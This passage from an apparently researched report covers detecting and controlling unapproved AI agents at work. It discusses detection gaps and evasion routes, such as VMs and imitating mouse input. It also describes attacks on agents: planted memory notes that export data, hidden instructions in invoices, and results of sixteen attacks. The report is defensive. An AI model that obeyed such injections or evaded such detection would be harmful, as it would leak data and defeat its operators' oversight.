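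A company could instead search for behaviour, but a lot of ordinary software also keeps a connection to an outside service and runs commands, as an agent does. Canale and Soulis call a program a "behavioural twin" if it does exactly what an agent does but connects to a service unrelated to AI. They tested two rules based only on connections and shells. Both flagged all three twins in the test, as well as a routine software installation. On one author's computer, the broader rule also flagged Windows Explorer.

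Agent Detector checks how a program behaves and which outside service it uses, drawing on a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for AI services. It caught each of 12 synthetic agents in at least three of five runs and never flagged any of nine harmless programs. These results are probably too favourable. The tests ran on one computer, and the developers had corrected Agent Detector after seeing earlier results from the same tests. Each scan also came within seconds of the agent starting, but in normal use scans are hourly.

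Many agents are visible only briefly, so the timing of a scan matters. When Canale and Soulis scanned at 40 random moments for an agent that connected only intermittently, they detected it 15 times. Agent Detector missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a Linux virtual machine, and one that reached its model through an unknown intermediary server. OpenClaw appeared after Canale and Soulis had designed the catalogue, so only Agent Detector's general rules could detect it.

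### Traffic to model providers

Encryption hides what the analyst's agent sends to the model. From its network equipment, the company can usually see the destination, size and time of each transfer, but not the invoice inside. Some companies install their own certificate on staff laptops to decrypt this traffic. That reveals far more, including things staff consider private, and it works only on devices the company manages.

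Even the destination of network traffic can be unclear. Many AI services share delivery networks with unrelated websites, and some agents reach their model through a reseller. Encrypted Client Hello, a newer standard, also hides the server's name. A model that runs on a laptop sends nothing outside. Canale and Soulis point out that an approved application and an unapproved script look the same from the network if they call the same provider.

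Agent Detector partly avoids this problem by reading Windows' temporary record of the domain names the computer has looked up, but those entries soon expire. In a test with agents that stayed connected for six minutes, the program identified the service in 168 of 288 scans, and never after the first 295 seconds.

The size and timing of encrypted messages still contain information. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used them to identify which of 50 online agents a person was using, with an F1 score of 0.866 (1 is perfect). F1 combines the share of real cases a detector finds with the share of its answers that are right. However, they wrote prompts to trigger each agent's most distinctive functions, which made the task easier than it would be in an office. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*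 (2026) also notes that in earlier research on recognising websites from encrypted traffic, laboratory performance did not necessarily carry over to realistic conditions.

### Permissions, code and receipts

The mail service records an agent's OAuth grant no matter where the agent runs, so these grants are among the most useful things to check. A program with an unknown publisher, a single user and permission to read and send mail is worth asking about. But the mail service's list doesn't include the analyst's finance token or show that her agent can open the shared drive. An agent that signed in through a browser with her password wouldn't appear in the list at all.

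Code repositories are a better place to look for engineers' agents. A security team can search them for agent libraries, model keys and the configuration files that connect agents to MCP servers. It can also search public code sites for the company's own tokens. A match could reveal an agent on a machine the company has never seen, but strangers could have found the token first. The analyst has no repository, so neither search would find her agent.

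Expense claims might show that an employee paid for AI model credit, a subscription or a rented server. They don't show whether the employee used the credit for an agent or a chatbot, and someone who spent only twenty dollars may not bother to claim it.

The table compares these methods for the four places where an agent might run.

| Method | Company laptop, employee's login and tokens | Personal device, employee's tokens | Rented server, copied tokens | Approved low-code platform, employee's or shared account |
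|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device records | Yes, if the search recognises the program | No | No | No |
| Traffic to model providers | Destination, size and timing | Only on the office network | No | No |
| OAuth grants and token lists | Access, but not what uses it | Access, but not what uses it | Access, but not what uses it | Often only an approved connection |
| Business application logs | Unusual behaviour | Unusual behaviour, perhaps from a home address | Unusual behaviour, often from a hosting company's address | Unusual behaviour, perhaps under a shared account |
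| Code and leaked keys | If the builder stored them in a repository | If the builder stored them in a repository | If the builder stored them in a repository | Rarely |
| Expense claims | If the employee claims the model credit | If the employee claims the model credit | If the employee claims the credit or the server | No, the company already pays |
| The platform's own records | No | No | No | Yes |
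| Asking staff | If they answer honestly | If they answer honestly | If they answer honestly | If they answer honestly |

An agent would be easier to find if the company paid for its model or if it had its own account in the finance system.

### An agent on a rented server

Suppose the analyst moves OpenClaw to a rented server, pays for the server and the model with her own card, and copies her tokens across. Unless she tells someone, the organisation can find the agent only by spotting unusual behaviour among the valid requests that reach the mail service and the finance system.

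The clearest clue to an unapproved agent might be the network address its requests come from. A request from a hosting company's data centre looks odd for an accounts analyst, although approved cloud software also sends requests from data centres. If the analyst ran the agent on a spare computer at home instead, its requests would come from the same address as her own when she works from home.

The company would then have to detect the agent from the timing, volume and sequence of its requests. The agent starts at seven every morning, even during her holiday. It might read eleven suppliers' records and draft eleven payments within minutes, whereas a person pauses to read each record and takes breaks. It can request a record directly without opening the screens that a person would click through. Unlike a script, it may also vary the sequence of its requests from one invoice to the next.

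None of these differences is conclusive. A conscientious analyst might also start at seven, and an approved integration might draft payments quickly. Timing also varies between agents. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a study of six web agents, found that ChatGPT's agent sent requests in short bursts separated by long pauses. It concluded that timing depended largely on how developers had designed the agent system, so a detector trained on one agent might miss another. The analyst could also slow her agent down.

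### Telling agents from people in a browser

Researchers have measured detection more thoroughly for agents that use a web browser. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four detectors to distinguish people from traditional bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a browser. Three detectors each classified between 30% and 39% of the agent sessions as human. The fourth identified every agent session, but it relied on features that the researchers considered brittle.

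When the researchers added "agent" as a third category, the detectors caught every agent session, even when the agent replayed real people's mouse movements. The evidence came from the software controlling the browser, not from the model's reasoning. That software clicked without producing the stream of movements a physical mouse sends. An agent that imitated a mouse through the operating system might therefore escape detection, but the study didn't test this.

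*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with 56 students on a test website. Some agents pasted their text, while others typed with only a few milliseconds between keys. A classifier that used typing, scrolling and mouse behaviour had an F1 score of 0.999, compared with 0.82 for one that used only browser characteristics, such as fonts and screen size. Cloudflare's commercial bot detector caught one of the seven agents.

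A company could use these methods on web pages where it can add a script to record clicks and keystrokes. They wouldn't help with the analyst's agent, which sends requests to the finance system through an API and so produces no clicks or keystrokes. Neither study tested detection from a business application's logs, which are the only technical evidence of what an agent on a rented server is doing.

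### How many alerts would be right?

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if few people run agents. Suppose a company has 10,000 accounts, 100 of which run unapproved agents (these numbers are invented). Its detector catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 2% of the other accounts. That produces 90 correct alerts and 198 false ones, so about 69% of the alerts are false.

| | Runs an agent | Does not | Total |
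|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 288 flags, about 31%, are correct. The 2% false-positive rate applies to the 9,900 accounts that aren't agents, so it produces 198 false flags, more than twice the number of correct ones. Catching all 100 agents would raise the share of correct flags only to 34%. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.2% would raise that share to 82%, which is why a second, independent piece of evidence is valuable.

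Small tests can't establish error rates this low. Agent Detector flagged none of nine harmless programs, but even if those nine had been chosen at random, the result would be consistent with a false-positive rate as high as 34%.

*ADR* (2026) describes a working system that looks for attacks in agents' sessions at a large organisation. Analysts judged 49% of its alerts to be false positives and 34% to be real problems. The other 17% were correct but harmless, mostly because the company's own security testers had caused them. The system was looking for attacks rather than unapproved agents, so these shares don't predict how a search for the analyst's agent would go, but they show how much checking an alert may need before anyone accuses an employee.

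### Why one search is not enough

An agent can write scripts, install tools and build other agents, so the number of unapproved programs may grow between searches. In Canale and Soulis's model, the company removes a share δ of its unapproved programs each month, while programs that contain agents create new ones equal to a share *r* of the total. This multiplies the total by 1 − δ + *r* each month, not counting programs that employees add themselves.

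If *r* is 10% and the company removes 5%, the total grows by 5% a month without any help from employees. If the company removes 15% and each employee adds one program every two months, the total eventually settles at 0.5 ÷ (0.15 − 0.10), or ten programs per employee. Canale and Soulis chose these values for illustration and know of no measurement of how often such programs create others, so their model is a reason to keep searching rather than a forecast.

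### What the company may monitor

Each of these searches also collects information about staff. Even an hourly record of which programs are running can show, over time, when the analyst works with her agent. Traffic analysis can also give clues to a person's occupation. Zhang and colleagues guessed people's occupations from the agents they used, and the right category was among the top three guesses for 69% of 49 real users.

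Laws on monitoring staff differ between countries. Canale and Soulis discuss the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires employers to have a legal basis for monitoring, collect no more data than necessary and inform staff. They expect most companies to rely on their legitimate interest in security. Consent is a poor basis because employees can rarely refuse freely. Canale and Soulis also advise companies to assume that an hourly scan of every laptop requires a formal assessment of its effect on people's rights.

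French law also requires an employer to tell staff about a monitoring tool before using it to collect information about them, and a company with at least 50 employees must first consult its works council. The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive and expects employers to check whether a less intrusive method would do.

Agent Detector is designed to limit intrusion on employees' privacy. It doesn't read prompts or the contents of files, and it records that a model key exists without storing the key. When it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the employee a notice about the company's policy, which she must acknowledge. By contrast, Microsoft's deployment guidance, which Canale and Soulis quote, says that Microsoft's scans run silently and that "end users are not notified or affected". A company can run Agent Detector without the notice at first,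 to count false alarms before interrupting anyone, but it still has a duty to tell staff about the monitoring.

Finding an agent on a rented server would require the most intrusive monitoring. To recognise unusual behaviour in the finance system, the company has to know what is usual for each employee, including when they start work and how quickly they process invoices. It would have to collect this data on everyone to find a few agents.

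### Asking people to come forward

The company could avoid much of this monitoring by offering an amnesty. It could give staff a month to register their agents, promise not to punish those who do, and ask what each agent does, where it runs and which accounts it uses. The analyst could answer in ten minutes, and she would mention the finance token and the rented server. The company would also learn more from her about why she built the agent than it could from any scan.

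Canale and Soulis expect most people who run unapproved agents to mean well, not to hide them and often not to know that a policy exists. But some will keep quiet. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people that they cite, 61% had avoided revealing when they used AI. An employee who expects to lose a tool that saves her ten hours a week has little reason to register it, even if nobody will punish her, but she would have more reason if registration could lead to approval. Canale and Soulis also cite a study of 27 unapproved systems in which companies shut some down after discovering them, replaced others and kept the rest under proper management.

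The company can promise not to discipline the analyst for building the agent, but it can't waive its legal duties if the agent has already leaked personal data. The amnesty should also exclude deliberate theft. The colleague who wants to take the supplier prices to a competitor wouldn't register his agent, so the company would still need to check grants and logs to find people like him, but it would have fewer honest employees' agents to sort through.

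## Which technical controls limit the harm?

Even after an amnesty, the company will have agents it doesn't know about, so it also needs to limit the damage they can do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk from an agent into how likely it is to fail and how much harm a failure could cause. Anthropic says better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely. But it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, access it would have refused to give a year earlier.

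The company can impose some controls on its own mail service, finance system and storage. These apply to any program that uses an account, even if nobody knows the program is an agent. Other controls, such as a sandbox, work only if the analyst sets them up or tells the company about her agent.

### Controls that apply to unknown agents

The company could have stopped the analyst's agent at the mail service's consent page. Microsoft recommends requiring an administrator's consent for powerful OAuth permissions. Under that rule, when the analyst clicked "Accept", the mail service would have sent a request to an administrator instead of issuing a token, and the company would have learned that the agent existed. Somebody has to answer every request, though, including those for harmless calendar apps. If answers take a week, staff will look for a way round, such as forwarding their invoices to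 a private mailbox. The rule covers only services that use this consent system. The analyst created her finance token on her own settings page, so the finance administrator would have to switch that option off separately.

Narrower tokens reduce what an agent can do. A mail token that permits reading but not sending would close one of the agent's three outlets. Short-lived tokens are meant to limit the harm from theft, because a token that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it a week later. However, services often also issue a longer-lived "refresh token", which a program can use to get new tokens without asking the user. An agent that runs every morning has to store the refresh token, and a thief can copy it too. Short lifetimes therefore help much more if the refresh token also expires, but then the analyst has to sign in more often.

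Device-bound login makes a copied token useless on another machine. It ties the token to a secret key that stays in a chip on the laptop, and the service checks that each request comes from a program that can use that key. This would prevent the analyst from moving her agent to a rented server, and an attacker from reading her mail on his own computer. It wouldn't stop the agent on her laptop, or an attacker who gives that agent orders. Some services don't support device-bound login, and staff must register each replacement laptop.

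Limits on bulk or irreversible actions protect against mistakes and thefts that depend on volume. The finance system could refuse more than 30 drafts a day from one account, and the shared drive could keep deleted folders for a month. These limits would stop an agent stuck in a loop and slow down the colleague who wants several thousand contracts, but they can't prevent a single wrong payment. They also have to cover every route into a system. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions didn't help PocketOS because it covered the website but not the API. Limits may also hold up the accounts department at the end of the year, so somebody needs the authority to raise them for a few days.

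The company already requires a second approval for payments, but in the Harbour case the manager compared two records that the agent had written. His approval would be a more reliable check if the finance system showed him the original invoice beside the supplier's registered name and bank details. The system could also require him to touch a physical security key, which would make it harder for him to hand the task to his own agent. Checking eleven invoices properly each week, at two minutes each, would take him 22 minutes.

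Accounts that people use for daily work should have no access to backups. The company can keep copies under a separate account and set the storage to block all deletions for a fixed period. Railway was able to restore PocketOS's database because it kept disaster backups at another site. A backup can't undo a leak, though, and copies kept for 30 days won't help if the company discovers an error in the sixth week. Copies that nobody can delete also cost money and complicate any legal duty to erase personal data.

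### Controls that need the builder's help

If a sandbox let the analyst's agent see only one folder, a careless instruction to "tidy up last year's invoices" couldn't affect the rest of the shared drive. OpenClaw's documentation from June 2026 warns that its sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary", though it materially limits access to files and processes. Sandboxes also differ in what they cover. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands, while its file tools and MCP servers run outside it. The main drawback of a sandbox is that the analyst has to add another folder each time the agent lacks a file, and she may eventually add the whole drive.

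Giving the agent its own identity separates its log entries from the analyst's and lets the company disable the agent without locking her out. Somebody has to create the extra account, remember to close it and pay for any licence.

Limiting an agent's outbound connections restricts where it can send data. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published advice on OpenClaw in May. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) recommends sending all of an agent's outgoing requests through a proxy, an intermediary program that forwards only those the company permits. The proxy can also inspect requests and limit how many the agent makes.

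A proxy that limits which addresses an agent can reach is useful even if somebody checks the agent's memory, as one of IMDA's examples shows. An attacker plants two notes in the memory at different times. One is an instruction to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing a financial report, and the other is an instruction to export any such collection to an outside backup location. Each note looks reasonable, so a reviewer might keep both. A proxy that permits only the model provider and the finance system would block the export. It would not help if the attacker's instruction used a permitted route, such as mail. The company also has to maintain the list of permitted addresses, and an agent that looks up suppliers' websites will keep needing new ones.

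The proxy can also hold the agent's tokens, an arrangement called credential injection. The agent sends a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real token after checking the request. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a version for programmers in which the proxy confirms that Claude is sending code only to the agreed branch of a project, then attaches the token. A malicious skill on the analyst's laptop would find no finance token to steal, but while running it could still make any request the proxy allows.

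Vetting skills reduces the chance of installing a malicious one. IMDA advises using skills with readable source code, a known publisher or verifiable evidence of how they were built. Microsoft also suggests fixing the version of each approved skill and reviewing updates. The reviewer must be able to read code, because automatic checks are easy to evade. Pirch and colleagues found that OpenClaw's audit checked for the risky function "eval", which runs text as code, but detected only one of the valid ways to write it. Even a careful review can miss a skill that fetches new instructions from its publisher after approval.

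Human confirmation makes the agent wait for a person's approval before taking a risky action. IMDA wants the surrounding system to enforce the wait where possible, because a model may lose or ignore an instruction to ask first. Too many requests lead people to switch confirmation off, as many users of coding agents have done. OpenAI therefore lets its coding agent Codex perform everyday low-risk actions without interruption and stops higher-risk ones for review. But even with the clearest display, volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study approved 24% of the unsafe requests.

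Logging helps the company work out what an agent did and what to repair, though it doesn't prevent anything. According to IMDA, OpenClaw by default keeps its logs in a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart. Pirch and colleagues add that most agents keep simple log files that a malicious skill can overwrite, and recommend storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. The logs may contain invoices and bank details, so the company also has to protect them.

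### From nine paths to one

The analyst's agent could read three private sources and use three outlets, which gave private data nine paths out. The company could rebuild it with one source and one outlet. A mail rule would copy incoming invoices to a folder, and a clerk or an existing system would add the matching purchase orders. The agent would have its own account, which could read only that folder. Its only outlet would be a queue of draft payments, which the manager reviews. It would have no access to mail, the web or Telegram.

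The finance token would let the agent create drafts but not read supplier records. The agent would submit a supplier number, an amount and an invoice number, and the finance system would fill in the registered bank details. A criminal's account number on an invoice could no longer redirect the payment, unless somebody had already registered that account.

With one source and one outlet, only one path remains, from the invoice folder to the draft queue. Like the original count, this one excludes the model provider, which still receives every invoice. The company could deal with that by signing a contract with the provider or running a model on its own computers.

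Several things can still go wrong on this path:

- **The wrong supplier or amount.** The agent might still confuse Harbour Packaging with Harbour Packing Supplies, or misread €3,180 as €8,130.
- **Duplicates.** If a confirmation gets lost, the agent may draft the same payment again. The finance system can catch this by refusing a second draft with the same supplier and invoice number.
- **Hidden instructions.** Text in one invoice could persuade the agent to raise the amount or to draft a payment for an invoice that doesn't exist.
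- **A small leak.** Many payments include a reference that the recipient can read. If the agent writes it freely, it could copy one supplier's prices into a payment to another. Restricting the reference to the invoice number would close this gap.
- **A genuine-looking fraud.** The agent may correctly process an invoice for goods that nobody ordered.

The manager is the last check on most of these, so the result depends on how carefully he reviews them. If the agent drafts 572 payments a year, 1% of the drafts are wrong and the manager approves 24% of the wrong ones, between one and two wrong payments would go out each year. This is only an illustration, because the 1% is invented and the 24% comes from volunteers judging a different kind of request, but it shows that review can greatly reduce errors without eliminating them.

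The smaller agent is also less useful. It can't write to a supplier about a missing purchase order, search old mail for a copy or take instructions from the analyst's phone. She would have to do those things herself, so the agent might save her five or six hours a week instead of ten.

### Which attacks did the defences stop?

The best measurements of these controls come from Pirch and colleagues' tests of 16 attacks on four agents. The kinds of attack that succeeded matter more here than each agent's total. The table shows how many attacks succeeded with the model Qwen3.5. Where some attacks didn't apply to an agent, it also shows how many did apply.

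| What the attacks tried to do | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run injected or downloaded commands (2 attacks) | 2 | 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 |
| Cross the boundaries between users, skills or tools (5) | 5 | 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 |
| Reach protected code, settings or keys (5) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Contact outside people or websites (2) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Tamper with logs or avoid an audit (2) | 2 | 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

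Sandboxing has the clearest results. Every agent except OpenClaw blocked at least four of the five attacks on protected code, settings and keys. Pirch and colleagues attribute these agents' two failures to minor mistakes in how IronClaw and NemoClaw applied their restrictions.

Network filtering helped less. NemoClaw was the only agent that refused to fetch an arbitrary web address, but it still messaged strangers. Its chat service was presumably a permitted destination, and nothing restricted whom it could contact there. A company that filters only web addresses would have the same gap.

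Ten of the 16 attacks failed against at least one of the four agents, so a product that combined the agents' defences might stop all ten. Pirch and colleagues similarly argue that developers could improve security without new research by combining existing mechanisms. Two of the other six attacks, extracting another user's secret and messaging strangers, worked on all four agents. The remaining four worked on every agent they applied to. None of them applied to IronClaw, partly because it has fewer features, so leaving out a feature can also be an effective defence.

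Pirch and colleagues think established techniques could also address the leak between users, for instance by giving each user a separate store of conversations and files. They don't list the capabilities they consider insecure by design, but the most likely candidate is the mixing of instructions and data in the text a model receives. They recommend addressing that problem by labelling text with its source and checking each tool request outside the model.

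A better model is not a dependable substitute for these controls. With GPT-5.5, all five attacks on protected code, settings and keys failed against OpenClaw, even though it had no sandbox. But the same model changed IronClaw's configuration when an attacker asked it to. In total, five attacks that failed against OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 succeeded against IronClaw with the same model. Whether a model refuses evidently depends on the program around it, and an employee cannot easily predict the result.

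### Microsoft's and Singapore's advice

Microsoft's February 2026 guidance sets out a minimum safe posture for organisations that decide to try OpenClaw. IMDA's case study covers more stages, from design to staff training.

| Topic | Microsoft | IMDA |
|---|---|---|
| Where to run the agent | A dedicated virtual machine or separate device | A dedicated device or separate cloud machine, with further safeguards |
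| Accounts and data | Dedicated accounts and non-sensitive data | The same, with an intermediary holding the credentials |
| Outgoing connections | Known destinations only | A proxy that permits, inspects and limits requests |
| Human approval | Before installing a skill | Before payments, important deletions, production changes and outside messages |
| Testing | Not in the minimum posture | Attempt forbidden actions, and check what happens when a person refuses |
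| Recovery | Back up the agent's state, reinstall regularly and rebuild after anything suspicious | Rebuild from a clean copy, and review memory and connected services too |

Microsoft and IMDA both assume that an attacker may eventually take over the agent, but they disagree somewhat about how to isolate it. Microsoft accepts a dedicated virtual machine, which imitates a separate computer, while IMDA warns that a virtual machine or container alone may not be enough. IMDA's reason is that programs can escape from containers, because containers share the core of the host's operating system. This applies less well to virtual machines, which normally run their own operating system. IMDA's warning still holds for both, because neither restricts what an agent can do with a valid mail token.

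On recovery, Microsoft explains that backing up OpenClaw's workspace folder saves the agent's working state without its credentials, whereas backing up the whole OpenClaw folder also saves its tokens. Anyone who stole the full backup would have the analyst's access. A workspace backup made after an attack could still restore a malicious note.

IMDA says more about checking that controls work. It warns that a setting elsewhere may prevent the system from enforcing a network restriction, so the company should ask the agent to do something forbidden and check whether the control stops it. It also wants important controls, such as the off switch and the logs, kept on a system that the agent can't change.

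IMDA tells users to install updates promptly. It cites the database OpenCVE, which listed over 400 CVE numbers for OpenClaw in late April. The list Pirch and colleagues used at about the same time had just over 100. If OpenCVE's count is right, most of the 470 advisories may have had CVE numbers after all, and a security team's view of OpenClaw's flaws depends heavily on which list it follows.

The agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because IMDA drew on the experience of Microsoft and several other organisations and lists Microsoft's guidance among its references. Neither document measures how much harm its recommendations prevent. Both also advise keeping OpenClaw away from sensitive data, which IMDA explicitly says includes financial information. That advice would rule out the analyst's agent, even in its one-path form.

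### Giving each agent its own identity

A dedicated account helps inside one company, but engineers are also working on identities that any service could check, including services run by other organisations. In a typical design, a company registers each agent with its owner, purpose and permissions, and the agent signs its requests with a secret key. Before the finance system accepts a draft, it checks the signature and looks in the registry to confirm that the agent is still active and may create drafts. If the agent acts for the analyst, the request identifies both.

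A registry alone doesn't stop unregistered agents, because the finance system would still accept the analyst's personal token. The company would have to stop accepting personal tokens from programs, but this would also break the old scripts and macros that some departments rely on.

An agent with a verified identity can still take the wrong action. If a hidden instruction in an invoice misleads a registered agent, the agent will sign the resulting request with a valid key. The permissions listed in the registry might limit the damage, but only if the person who registered the agent kept them narrow.

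Schemes for agent identity and authorisation are still developing. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence sought comments on a concept paper proposing a project to apply existing identity and authorisation standards to agents. In May, IMDA described protocols for fine-grained, role-based control of agents as still in development. Some companies already use their own arrangements. OpenAI lists agent identity among the controls it uses to run persistent agents like OpenClaw, along with sandboxing, automatic review, and control services separate from the agent.

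### Defaults in OpenClaw 2.0 and NanoClaw

Most controls that depend on the builder are optional, so default settings largely determine whether an employee like the analyst has them. TechSpot reported that OpenClaw 2.0 still left its sandbox off by default. Its simpler installation most benefits less technical users, who are also the least likely to know they should turn the sandbox on.

Developers have practical reasons for leaving a sandbox off. Nanobot's sandbox works only on Linux, so its developers disabled it by default to keep the program working on Windows and Macs. A sandbox also blocks some features that attract people to an agent, such as the ability to work with any file on the computer.

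OpenClaw 2.0 did improve security in other ways. TechSpot mentions masked requests for credentials, which keep secrets out of the chat history and the text sent to the model. It also shows where a plug-in came from before installing it, can restrict file access to a workspace, and cancels an earlier approval if an automated task starts behaving differently. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* adds that the installer stops if it would expose OpenClaw on a network without a login. That should leave fewer control pages open to strangers, at least among new installations.

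OpenClaw 2.0 also lets several people work in the same agent session, with permission to read, suggest changes or take part. Help Net Security reports that its developers don't consider these permissions a security boundary, so a department would be wrong to rely on them to keep salary data from some of its members.

OpenClaw's developers argue that their design is safer than putting a whole agent in a virtual machine, because it separates a trusted gateway, which holds the credentials, from the untrusted place where tools run. The principle is sensible, and credential injection relies on it too. But according to the June documentation, tools run on the host computer, alongside the gateway, when the sandbox is off. An analyst who accepts the defaults on her laptop therefore gets much less separation than the design allows.

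NanoClaw, a smaller open-source alternative to OpenClaw, runs its agents in containers by default, which gives them some separation from the rest of the user's computer. It appeared on 31 January 2026, and VentureBeat described it as a lighter and more secure version of OpenClaw.

If the analyst had chosen NanoClaw, which uses a container, a malicious skill would have had more trouble reading her other files. But she would still have needed to connect her mail and the finance system, and a container doesn't change what the access tokens for those systems permit. Pirch and colleagues didn't test NanoClaw. NemoClaw, which also uses a container, blocked most attempts to reach protected files and settings but none of the five attacks across the boundaries between users, skills and tools.

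## Should organisations ban these agents or provide approved ones?

Once the analyst's employer finds out about her agent, it could forbid such agents, allow them for a few harmless tasks, or offer her an approved one with controls such as a separate account and a sandbox. Organisations have tried all three since OpenClaw appeared, and some have changed their policies within months.

### Forbidding them

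Several technology companies banned OpenClaw within weeks of its rise. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes a Wired report about a Meta executive who told his team to keep the program off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs. He considered it unpredictable and feared a privacy breach. Jason Grad, who runs the internet proxy company Massive, describes his policy as "mitigate first, investigate second". He warned his 20 employees about OpenClaw on 26 January 2026, before any of them had installed it.

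Grad's policy makes sense for a new program that nobody has reviewed. A company that waits two months loses some hours the program would have saved, but it can't take back customer records once they leak. A ban also takes few resources, which matters to a firm of 20 people with nobody to review each agent.

The effect of a ban depends on its wording. The Meta executive's warning, as Wired reported it, covered work laptops, so an employee could obey it by moving the agent to a home computer, where the company would see less of it. Grad also told staff to keep OpenClaw away from "work-linked accounts", a rule that would cover the analyst's mail and finance tokens wherever her agent ran.

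China's restrictions are the best-known government example. In March 2026 government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices, according to *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star and based on unnamed sources. The notices were not a blanket ban, because some prohibited OpenClaw outright, even on personal phones that used the employer's network, while others required only prior approval. Several instructed organisations to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal.

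### Keeping them to low-risk tasks

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies in Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States take a middle position. In joint guidance, they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also advise organisations to consider alternatives, including abolishing the tedious task the agent would do.

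The agencies' reason is that nobody can yet test agents reliably. Small changes in wording can alter the results of existing evaluations, which only partly reproduce real working conditions. Until methods and standards mature, the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise reversibility over efficiency. Organisations can then widen an agent's access in stages as they gain experience.

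Some employers already had similar rules for chatbots. *LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations* (2025) describes software companies in fields such as cars and aviation that forbid staff to generate code with a chatbot but allow uses such as writing emails. These companies prefer chatbots they host or license, because they can store employees' prompts in case they need them later.

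The drawback is that the tasks people most want to hand over are often sensitive. An agent that handles only low-risk tasks is safe to approve, but it won't save the analyst ten hours a week. The agencies' advice would exclude her invoices because they contain bank details and lead to payments, so she would still have a reason to build her own agent.

### Providing an approved path

Gartner (2026) argues that blocking agents is "not a long-term solution". Its analyst Max Goss says employees who can't do their work in approved tools will probably go around the organisation's controls and use unapproved AI, which he considers far riskier. Gartner recommends six steps:

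1. **Set rules** for who may build and share agents, and which connections they may use.
2. **Keep an inventory** of approved and unapproved agents.
3. **Give each agent an identity and permissions**, review them, and retire agents that nobody needs.
4. **Govern the information** that agents can reach, and keep it up to date.
5. **Monitor agents' behaviour** and correct those that exceed their purpose.
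6. **Train staff** and support a community in which they share good practice.

The first step would matter most for the analyst. If she could request a finance connection and get an answer within days, she would have less reason to install a skill written by a stranger. The company would also learn about the agent before it had access to any invoices.

But all six steps take staff and money. Gartner reports that only 13% of organisations think they have the right governance for agents. If the approved path existed only as a policy document, or if requests took six months to approve, the analyst would be in roughly the same position as under a ban.

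### Do bans push use out of sight?

Gartner presents no data on employees' behaviour to support its warning, and the same press release promotes its paid research. Others who make the claim, or supply figures for it, also sell products. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* reports a survey by PagerDuty, an AI operations company, in which 66% of office professionals said they had used AI tools for work that they thought their employer did not permit. The survey is evidence that people break rules, but it can't show whether the rules reduced use because it doesn't show how many people would have used the tools without them.

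The claim is about both whether a ban reduces use and whether it makes the remaining use harder to see. No study in this report measured either effect for agents before and after an employer banned them. The closest evidence is about chatbots.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a late-2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations, including accountants and office clerks. Among workers whose employers did not encourage chatbots, provide them or offer training, 41% had used one at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged chatbots but did nothing else, the figures were 76% and 18%. Many people therefore use these tools without any support from their employer, but encouragement seems to increase use substantially.

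The 41% figure includes workers whose employers allowed chatbots or had no policy, so it is not the rate under a ban. Only about 6% of employers prohibited chatbots. Workers also reported their own use, and some may have hidden it. *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (2024), an earlier study by the same researchers, found that employer restrictions often hindered workers who saw potential in the tool, which suggests that some workers do obey such restrictions.

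Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT was closer to an experiment. The country's data protection authority imposed it at the start of April 2023, and the service returned at the end of the month. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compares programmers' activity in Italy with that in Austria, France and Spain, using data on more than 36,000 GitHub users. In the first two working days of the block, less experienced programmers in Italy became about 10% more likely to produce some output, but the effect then shrank. Experienced programmers there got slightly less routine work done.

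Italy's ban probably did stop some people at first, since output should not have changed if everyone had evaded it immediately. But others soon looked for a way round it. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the first version of the study, found a sharp rise in Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. Use of unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, also rose on the first working day. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that searches for VPNs fell back to their earlier level once Italy lifted the ban. This timing suggests that people were searching for ways to evade the ban, though searches don't show whether they succeeded.

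A study of scientists found no sign that restrictions kept use low. For *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) trained a program to recognise vocabulary typical of early ChatGPT, such as "delve", and applied it to the abstracts of scientific preprints. By August 2023 it detected ChatGPT in about 12.6% of them, and use was higher in countries where OpenAI did not offer the service, such as China and Russia. Scientists who write in a second language have more reason to want help, so the researchers also compared Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still higher in those with restrictions. However, this result depends heavily on China, which produced over 80% of the preprints from restricted countries. The study also can't show how much Chinese scientists would have used ChatGPT if it had been freely available.

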